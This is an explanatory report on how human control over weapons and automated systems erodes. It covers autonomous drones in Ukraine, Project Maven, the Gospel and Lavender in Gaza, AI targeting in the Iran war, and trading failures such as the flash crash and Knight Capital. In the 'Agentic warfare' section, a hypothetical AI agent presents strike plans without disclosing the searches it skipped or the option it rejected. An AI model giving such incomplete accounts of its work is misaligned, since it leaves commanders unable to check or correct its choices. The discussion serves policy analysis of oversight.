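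In *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, Ruberry (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. No human was in the loop during the last stage of the attack, but a person still chose to send an armed drone to a petrol station. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before it reached the fuel tanks. The software did not mistake civilians for soldiers. A pilot might have avoided the building, but might then have blown up the tanks.

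Ukraine may have gone further two years earlier. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test in which ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no connection to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. UNITED24 Media reports that piloted drones later showed the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Kokhanovskyy is the only source for the account, which he gave at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the account as unconfirmed.

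| Drone | Who or what follows the target | Who or what finds it | Who decides on that target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lupynis | Software | Pilot | Pilot, before the lock |
| Spiderweb quadcopters | Pilot, or software if the link fails | Pilot | Pilot |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | Software | Operator picks the site, software the object | Nobody after launch |
| V2U, as Ukraine describes it | Software | Software | Nobody after launch |
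| Kargu-2 in Libya | Software | Disputed | Disputed |
| Ukraine's reported 2024 test | Software | Software | Nobody after launch |

The users of a drone that attacks whatever it recognises decide before launch to attack every target it might find. The drone does not weigh whether to attack each one, so the last column lists "nobody" rather than "software".

### The tanks that scattered

Deciding in advance works well when the target doesn't move. Aircraft parked on an airfield are likely to still be there when the drones arrive, but the tank formation in Just Security's example had twenty minutes to break up before the swarm reached it.

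After twenty minutes, a tank moving at 20 kilometres an hour could be nearly 7 kilometres from where the scouts saw it, anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. After five minutes, the circle would cover only about 9 square kilometres. Suppose there were ten tanks, and every 10 square kilometres of the surrounding land held one other vehicle that the software could confuse with them, such as a wreck, a tractor or a tank from another unit. After five minutes, the drones could find the ten chosen tanks and about one other vehicle. After twenty, they could find the ten tanks and about fourteen others, so most of the possible targets would be vehicles that nobody had selected.

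The original choice still covers the ten tanks if something connects each of them to the formation, such as a reconnaissance drone that kept them all in view and sent their new positions to the swarm. If the drones only look for the shape of a tank, the order has in effect become "attack any tank around here". By the Pentagon's definitions, the attack would then have changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous during the flight, without anyone changing the software.

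The reason for the attack may also no longer apply. Ten tanks advancing together are an obvious threat. Twenty minutes later, one of them may have stopped beside an occupied house or been abandoned by its crew. Just Security notes that if the swarm then broke the laws of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack was responsible.

A commander could deal with much of this by approving a search instead of a formation. The approval might cover any tank inside a particular two-kilometre square for the next ten minutes, with no more than ten attacks. These attacks would still be autonomous, but the commander would have to consider what else might be in the square, which they don't have to do when they approve a formation and leave the rest to the drones.

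### More accurate, but harder to call off

Terminal guidance can make an attack more discriminating. A pilot who loses the video feed 250 metres from the target cannot control where the drone comes down, and in a town it may hit someone's home. A drone that stays locked on to a military truck is more likely to hit it.

But the lock also fixes the pilot's decision while the situation can still change. In ten seconds, a civilian car can pull up beside the truck, or soldiers can get out and surrender. When jamming cuts an ordinary drone off from its pilot, the attack usually fails, but a guided drone goes on to strike.

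Suppose there are 1,000 attacks under jamming, and in 20 of them the target becomes a wrong one after the pilot loses contact. If 30 per cent of ordinary drones still hit, they hit 6 wrong targets and 294 right ones. If 75 per cent of guided drones hit, they hit 15 wrong targets and 735 right ones. The guided attacks kill more people by mistake, but both kinds of drone make about one mistake for every 49 successful strikes. The ordinary drones missed the other 14 wrong targets by luck, since their pilots had lost contact and could not choose to spare anyone.

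Guidance compares much less favourably if the pilot could have kept a link, for instance through a fibre-optic cable, because a pilot who can still see the target might call off many of the 20 bad attacks. So it makes sense to let software take over when the link fails, but not to ignore the pilot while the link works. Crews may still be tempted to hand over sooner, because it is easier to lock on early and start preparing the next drone.

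### What Ukrainians say about keeping a person in the decision

Up to 2024, Ukrainian officers and manufacturers generally told CSIS that they wanted to take soldiers out of direct combat and automate as much as they could, because Russia had far more people to lose, but that they wanted a human to decide on each attack. The head of testing at The Fourth Law, call sign Stab, likewise told NPR in October 2026 that humans select the target. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, compared its drones to calculators and said they were no more likely to rise up than a warehouse of artillery shells.

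The company's intentions are a better guide to what will happen to the pilot than Azhnyuk's view about an uprising, though he is probably right about that. Its development plan, as described to CSIS, starts with guiding a drone on its final approach, then adds dropping bombs, recognising targets, navigating without GPS, and taking off and landing. The company hopes that with the first three, a pilot would only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map, and the drone would attack and return in radio silence. No single step sounds like a decision to remove the human, but together they would leave the pilot with no radio link through which to stop an attack.

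Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media, although the country has no official overall policy on autonomous weapons. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told the outlet that such a requirement is an illusion, because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. His objection applies more to a pilot whose software has already marked a possible target than to one who has found a tank in the video unaided. CSIS described a Ukrainian kit, ZIR, that could detect targets by itself and lock on from a kilometre away.

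Practice moved quickly in 2026. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described drones that homed in only after an operator had chosen the target. A year later, Kokhanovskyy's account became public and Molniya drones were flying over Zaporizhzhia in large numbers. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said Ukraine is testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes how computers on the ministry's long-range drones take over from manual guidance for the final approach. In 2024, the Lyutyi, a prominent long-range drone, still relied mainly on an operator for that stage.

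Flying without a radio link can also make drones harder to detect. Three days before the fatal attack, Zakharchenko (2026) warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that the new Molniyas might evade early warning from conventional drone detectors. Many of these detectors work by picking up radio signals, so they can't detect a drone that never contacts its pilot. Militaries would still have this reason to leave the pilot out even if drones were better protected against jamming.

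Some developers doubt that anyone can halt the trend. LB.ua's interview with Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, is titled *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop the development", 2026). The interview also describes the Bumblebee, a drone that Ukrainian soldiers can use with or without a pilot, from a company founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step.

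Checking what these drones will attack is also getting harder, because developers retrain the recognition software as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out that testing one version can take longer than producing the next, and that a small change in the training data can alter a system's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. A pilot who chooses the target can make up for some of those changes, but a drone that finds its own target will act on them.

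## Software that picks targets: Project Maven, Gaza and the move to AI agents

A drone that finds its own target is an autonomous weapon. Software in a headquarters can also find targets for an ordinary missile, but the missile counts as semi-autonomous if an officer still selects the target from the software's suggestions. The pressure to use such software comes mostly from the volume of imagery to review. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded so much video that analysts never watched some of it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that in 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, said one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

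### Project Maven, from labels to orders

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 so that software could examine images before people did. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps then used Maven to connect intelligence analysts with artillery. In the summer of 2020, at a base in North Carolina, a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers checked the image and confirmed the target, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The corps continued developing what became the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

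| Period | What the software did | What people still did | Gain that justified the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | Labelled objects in drone video | Studied the footage and planned any strike with other systems | Analysts could cover more video |
| 2020 exercise | Proposed a target and messaged a launcher | Confirmed the target | A faster link from analysts to artillery |
| 2023–24 exercises | Combined many sensors, highlighted targets, carried requests up the chain of command | Chose or dismissed targets and gave permission | About 20 staff matched a cell of more than 2,000 |
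| From late 2024 | Answered questions in plain language and looked for patterns across thousands of detections | Asked the questions and judged the answers | Targeting five times as fast, by one official's estimate |
| By March 2026 | Ranked the available weapons and passed on the order to strike | Selected the target and the weapon on a screen | One system instead of eight or nine |

The staffing figures come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the corps built the system. The larger cell handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, and many consider it the most efficient in American military history. The comparison probably makes the software look better than it is, because the exercises used practice targets while the Iraq cell worked in a real war.

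Army leaders hoped that Maven would let units make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If all 20 people in the smaller cell did nothing but decide, each would have 72 seconds per target. If only five of them had the authority to decide, each would have 18 seconds. At the same rate, each person in a cell of 2,000 would have two hours.

A person can easily confirm in 72 seconds that the object in a clear photograph is a tank. That check is worth making, because in tests Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for the corps' human analysts. But that isn't enough time to find out who lives in the house next to the tank, unless somebody has already looked into it.

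Language models arrived in November 2024, when Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. According to CSIS, an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models added a fivefold gain.

These steps kept the officer who approves a strike but removed much of the work between detecting a target and approving the strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems. Those transfers were slow, but each one put the target in front of another person who might notice a mistake. Dropping them was much like skipping the human reviews in Karnofsky's proposal, except that few people would have thought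 of the transfers as reviews, so nobody had to decide that dropping them was safe.

Maven is now in routine use. It grew from about 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

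### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military also had more data than its analysts could handle. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call, drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. It describes the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army's AI-based target centre produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, while in the past the army had sometimes produced 50 a year. One person who worked at the centre compared it to a factory and said staff felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

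A second system, Lavender, marked people. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023. By their account, it worked like this:

1. Developers gave the software data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which characteristics they shared. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples for a machine of this kind, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.
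2. The software looked for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.
3. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list had 37,000 names.
4. An officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man, because the army assumed that the groups' military wings included no women.
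5. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", signalled when the man entered his family's home, and the air force bombed it. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

At first, Lavender was only an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correct. The army then stopped requiring officers to look at the reasons for a score. If that sample was representative, some 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were not militants. Because the software scored Gaza's whole population, it could list that many people in error while marking only about one in 600 of the residents who were not militants.

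Pressure for more targets probably made the list less accurate. A senior officer called B. said that on days without enough high-scoring people, the army attacked people with lower scores. "They really shouted at us," B. recalled. If, for example, 20,000 people score above the first threshold and 10 per cent of them are not militants, the list contains 2,000 errors. A lower threshold might add 10,000 people, of whom 40 per cent are not militants because the evidence against them is weaker. The list would then contain 6,000 errors among 30,000 names, doubling the error rate to 20 per cent, although officers may still be quoting the result of the original sample. B. also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

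The 20-second check could do little about such mistakes. It would catch a woman wrongly placed on the list, but not a man whose relative had given him a militant's old phone, an error that B. called common. The soldiers in North Carolina could recognize the tank by sight, but nobody can tell from a man's voice whether he belongs to Hamas. Extra time would have helped only if the officer had used it to examine the underlying intelligence.

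The pace of the bombing does not fully explain why the checks were so short. The table uses +972 Magazine's strike totals for five Israeli campaigns in Gaza.

| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

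The target centre had hundreds of staff. If 200 of them had spent eight hours a day checking targets, they would have had nearly four hours for each target struck. They surely had other work, but this estimate suggests that the short checks were partly a choice. One officer, who defended relying on Lavender, said that junior militants were not worth the manpower and time.

### The Israeli military's account

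The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject these claims. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF said it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. The IDF also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

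The first of these claims is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, whom +972 Magazine calls "Col. Yoav". Yoav described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said the army had used it in 2021. Yoav's team ranked the results and set a threshold, but people made the final decisions.

The claim about analysts is harder to test. The IDF described what its directives require and the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be accurate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible. The main disagreement is over how much checking follows the software's initial analysis.

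The officers are anonymous, and outsiders cannot verify their figures. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the systems, but that the available evidence points more to speed than to accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools, including the Gospel and Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

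If +972 Magazine's reports are accurate, the civilian deaths they describe resulted from commanders' decisions as well as software. Commanders reportedly decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing regardless of rank, to bomb them at home, and to accept more civilian deaths per strike. Under those rules, even a perfectly accurate target list would have led to the deaths of many families. Lavender made it possible to apply the rules to tens of thousands of people, which would have taken far too long by hand.

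### Could targeting software protect civilians?

The Israeli military says the Gospel reduces civilian casualties, while critics call the system unproven at best, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Settling the question would require comparing similar strikes with and without the software, using data that only the military has.

The claim is reasonable in principle. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did the collecting, analysts would have much more time to find out who was in a building. Software can also compare targets with lists of schools and hospitals, and it does not act out of revenge. B. said, "The machine did it coldly," and trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend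 two days earlier.

The effect on civilians depends on what commanders do with the time the software saves them. Suppose a headquarters strikes 100 targets a month and ten of them are wrong. If the software halves the error rate and nothing else changes, five are wrong. If the headquarters also strikes ten times as many targets, 50 are wrong.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without making the analysis less rigorous. That is possible, but a cell of 20 doing the work of 2,000 uses most of the gain to reduce staff. A cell of 200 would still need 90 per cent fewer people than the original 2,000, and could give each target ten times as much human attention as the cell of 20.

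### What is known about the Iran war

The United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about 42 an hour. CSIS calls that a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites White House figures showing that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 14 an hour. Both rates are far below 1,000 decisions an hour, but each strike also needs an aircraft or a missile, and staff may consider many targets that are never attacked.

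Officials have confirmed that Maven helped identify targets and choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported.

Claude was part of Maven by then. Palantir's chief executive said in March that its products were integrated with Anthropic's, and a senior Pentagon official said the department had depended on a single AI vendor. The reports that Claude helped with the strikes on Iran rely mostly on unnamed sources. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report, cites two people who said most parts of the military used Claude with Maven daily. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Central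 Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. Only hours before the attack, President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude after a contract dispute with Anthropic. As of 5 March, the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using the model, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026).

The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority. But Maven also contains other models, including ones that detect objects in images, so Claude itself may not have picked the targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude did not recommend targets directly and worked more like an interface that coordinated the other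 parts, though this is an inference from public reporting.

A language model can influence the choice of targets even when it serves only as an interface. If an officer asks for the ten most important radar stations, the model may have to interpret "important", search the data and summarise the results. Which ten stations the officer sees then depends partly on the model's interpretation, even if other software found them all.

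On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of the military base next door. It was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016, but American intelligence data still listed it as a military site. Officials told the New York Times that human error was more likely to blame than new technology. Klare writes that the school was on a target list generated by AI without adequate human supervision, but that it is unclear whether AI played a role in the strike.

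Defense One concludes that the targeting process had become too fast for people to verify the data. This is plausible but unproven, since the outdated entry could have caused the same error in a slower process. A slower process would have given analysts more chances to compare the entry with a recent photograph, although software could also have made that comparison. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. A cruise missile that flies to coordinates chosen by an operator fits the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, and the error in Minab came before the launch.

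### Agentic warfare

Maven's users still request much of what the software produces. In the *agentic warfare* that Scale AI promotes, AI agents would carry out a series of steps on their own before proposing a plan.

Suppose a commander tells an agent to clear the valley of radars by nightfall. The agent sends a drone along the northern road, requests satellite images, rules out most of the vehicles it finds and simulates several attacks. It then presents three plans, each with a weapon, a time and an estimate of civilian deaths, and the commander picks the second. No weapon has fired without approval, but the commander does not know that the agent never searched the southern road, or that it rejected a fourth plan to wait until a target truck had left a village, because waiting would have missed the deadline.

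Parts of such a system already exist. Maven's Agent Studio gives users AI assistants that can use their organisation's information, according to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. The tool that Tucker reported on in June was meant to give commanders new target options within seconds. Concerns remained about how to govern such agents. In all these examples, the agents advise people and do not order strikes.

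In a memo of 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, made Maven a "program of record", which gives it a more secure place in the budget. He wanted "AI-enabled decisionmaking as the cornerstone" of the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. The Pentagon then asked Congress for $2.3 billion to spend on Maven and a related system in 2027. Defense One sees the Pentagon's demand for such technology as a sign that it is carrying out at least part of its AI Acceleration Strategy. The presidential memorandum that ordered a review of Directive 3000.09 also told agencies to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI in intelligence and warfighting.

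Progress may be slower than these documents suggest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the plan and was not tracking progress towards specific goals.

### Why rules for weapons may not cover it

Under Directive 3000.09, the weapon in the valley is semi-autonomous because the commander selected the target, no matter how much the agent did beforehand. Just Security says it is unclear where agentic warfare would fit in the Pentagon's definitions, and suggests that in future the autonomy may lie mainly in a network of connected systems rather than in any one weapon.

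Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, also consider the directive too limited. They would set separate limits for each function of a system, giving more freedom to software that gathers and sorts intelligence and requiring immediate human approval to designate or attack a target. These limits would have been easy to apply to Maven in 2017. They are harder to apply when the sorting produces a ranked list of targets, because ranking targets is already a large part of designating them. Annett and Giordano also propose a permanent record of what the system and its operators did, which would help more if it included the searches the agent skipped and the plans it rejected.

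Legal reviews of new weapons have a similar gap. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the states bound by it to check whether a new weapon would be legal to use. The Cove raises the question of whether armed forces should review decision-support software again whenever its developer retrains or replaces the model. The case for doing so is strong because the new model may recommend different targets even if the screen looks the same.

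### Approving every strike while deciding little

Approval is *nominal* when a person formally authorises each strike but has little influence over which strikes go ahead. According to +972 Magazine, an officer checked each name before a bombing, so Lavender's users were in the loop. But B. said of the 20-second check, "I had zero added value as a human".

A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers approve recommendations without properly checking them. If 98 of 100 recommendations are sound, a careful reviewer approves 98 and a careless one may approve all 100, a difference that would be easy to miss in the records. One way to tell the two apart is to insert some deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many each reviewer rejects, much as researchers do in experiments on automation bias.

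Commanders have always relied on work they could not repeat themselves. In a scenario from The Cove, an Australian officer has 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's software recommends with a confidence of 0.94. Intelligence staff whom the officer has never met spent sixteen hours studying the target. The officer's approval can still be meaningful, because other people have examined the evidence and the officer can question them. Software is different if nobody can explain its recommendation, and a fault in one widely used program can cause the same mistake in many headquarters at once. Even if the confidence score is accurate, about one in seventeen targets with that score will be wrong.

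The Cove suggests requiring a second person's approval for riskier strikes and flagging recommendations from recently updated models. It also suggests that a legal officer ask whether the target would be lawful on evidence independent of the AI. Without such evidence, the commander cannot check the recommendation, even with more time, and can only trust it or refuse. The article notes that commanders are allowed to refuse, but an officer whose superiors are demanding more targets may find that difficult.

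## Stock trading and cyber defence: automation with automatic stops

Users of Maven and Lavender still had a person approve each strike, however briefly. Stock traders stopped approving individual orders years ago because waiting for approval put their programs at a disadvantage against faster ones. Exchanges, regulators and trading firms rely instead on automatic limits and pauses, many of which they added or tightened after two expensive failures.

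### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, with markets already falling over the debt crisis in Europe, a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-minis, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. It wanted to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it held. Staff at two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed what happened next and published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

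| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The company starts a program to sell the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose programs had been buying, start to sell as well, and the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Those programs trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their combined holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
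| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| 2:40–3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds go through at prices more than 60% away from those of moments before |

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the company's program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. If investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, although no new investors have arrived. The program sold the first 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of the same size, the company had used some manual trading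 and programs that took account of price, and selling the first 75,000 took more than five hours.

The sale was not the only cause. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) blamed "no one culprit" and pointed out that buyers were already scarce by mid-afternoon. In 2015, US prosecutors charged London trader Navinder Sarao over large E-mini sell orders that he never meant to complete. He pleaded guilty the next year, but it is still unclear how much his orders contributed to the crash.

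The five-second pause was too short for a person to work out what was going on, but long enough to interrupt the programs' reactions to each other and let buyers' orders build up. The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, though it is only one case. The pause also covered only the E-mini. Traders had already carried the selling into other markets, where many firms' programs shut down and left almost no sensible offers to buy. Some shares sold for a cent. The circuit breakers that could have halted the whole stock market did not trigger, because they required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index and the Dow fell by at most a little over 9 per cent.

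### Knight Capital loses $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, got into trouble through its own software. In July 2012 one of its technicians forgot to copy new software to one of eight servers that sent orders to exchanges. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code split a customer's order into smaller ones, and it had once counted the shares traded to determine when to stop. Programmers moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the old code, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

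When the market opened on 1 August, the new orders activated the old code. While handling 212 customer orders, the server made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of others by mistake. It lost over $460 million, which left it close to bankruptcy. *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reported that the SEC later fined the company $12 million.

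Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened, so Knight had people on the loop. But their monitoring screen didn't display the limits they were supposed to enforce, gave no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the software while it was still trading and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers began running the old code too. Staff had also received 97 automated emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

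An automatic limit would have done much better. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have halted trading within a second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped it after about 40 seconds, with a loss of roughly $7 million if losses grew in proportion to the positions.

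### What replaced human approval

American markets now have several kinds of automatic stop. People choose the thresholds in advance, when they have time to think, and software enforces them.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | Halts trading for 15 minutes at the first two levels and for the rest of the day at the third |
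| Price band | A share moves too far from its average price over the past five minutes | Blocks trades outside the band, and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge |
| Order limit | An order looks mistaken or would take a firm past its credit or capital limit | Rejects the order before it reaches the exchange |
| Kill switch | A person or a preset limit | Cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones |

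The evidence is strongest for order limits, because it is easy to calculate how much money one would have saved Knight. But the SEC had already adopted a rule in 2010 requiring such limits, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm complied. They had checked that the existing controls worked as intended without considering what would happen if the order software malfunctioned.

Market-wide pauses are harder to judge. Circuit breakers halted American trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and each time trading resumed without anything like the one-cent trades of 2010. Prices still fell a long way, and nobody knows how far they would have fallen without the halts. Pauses can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, which made it harder to value funds that held paused shares. China introduced a market-wide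 breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, because investors rushed to sell before the next halt, which helped trigger it.

### Could there be a flash war?

Paul Scharre, the analyst who watched the Aegis demonstration, argues that rival weapons could escalate a conflict as quickly as the trading programs drove down prices, which he calls a *flash war*. In a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that each side has to speed up to match the other, until people struggle to control how their systems interact. Neither side can test this interaction beforehand, because neither will share its software with the other.

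Suppose two countries' drones patrol the same strait, and each side's software responds to an attack with 1.5 times the force it received. If each response takes two seconds, the tenth comes after 20 seconds and is about 58 times as strong as the first attack. If officers on both sides took ten minutes over each response, the ten responses would take an hour and 40 minutes, which would give the two sides time to talk by phone.

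The escalation also depends on how strongly each side replies. If one side still answers each attack with 1.5 times its force but the other with only 0.6 times, each exchange is 10 per cent weaker than the last and the fighting dies down. One country can therefore prevent a flash war without the other's agreement, provided its software measures attacks correctly and its leaders accept taking more damage than they inflict, which a government that fears looking weak may not do.

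The biggest difference from the stock market is that no authority can halt every army at once. An exchange can halt all trading in a contract because it receives every order for it. After the flash crash, exchanges also cancelled the trades that had gone through at prices more than 60 per cent off, but nobody can cancel a missile strike. Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that regulators have installed in markets. Falling share prices also attract bargain hunters, whose buying helps to end a crash, whereas an attack tends to provoke another attack.

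But war is usually much slower than trading. Drones need time to reach their targets, launchers run out of missiles, and damaged ships need repairs. These delays give people a chance to intervene even if nobody planned for it. An accidental battle over a strait seems quite plausible, but a whole war fought in minutes does not, unless it involves nuclear weapons or takes place on computer networks.

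The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, wants armed forces to build automatic circuit breakers into military AI. Scharre also prefers circuit breakers to a total ban on autonomous weapons, because he considers a ban unrealistic, according to a summary by Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him. The easiest kind to build would cap how many shots a group of drones can fire before it has to wait for a person, much like the order limit that Knight lacked. Such a cap needs no agreement with the enemy and would limit the damage from many software faults. A pause that binds both sides is much harder to achieve, because a force that stops for even five seconds may be helpless against a fast missile. An enemy that learned what triggers the pause could also set it off on purpose.

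### Defending computer networks

Cyber conflict fits the flash war argument better than physical combat, since software can act across thousands of computers without moving anything. Defenders also have a growing reason to let machines respond. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the institute's finding that AI agents are making rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios. It also introduces joint work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on how AI could help defenders.

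In September 2026 nobody had seen a surge in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. By 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using familiar weaknesses, but AI let them work faster and more cheaply, and find in minutes a mistake that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A security team that takes half an hour to answer an alarm at night is too slow for attacks like these. The NCSC added that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, so automatic response is neither the only remedy nor the first one to try.

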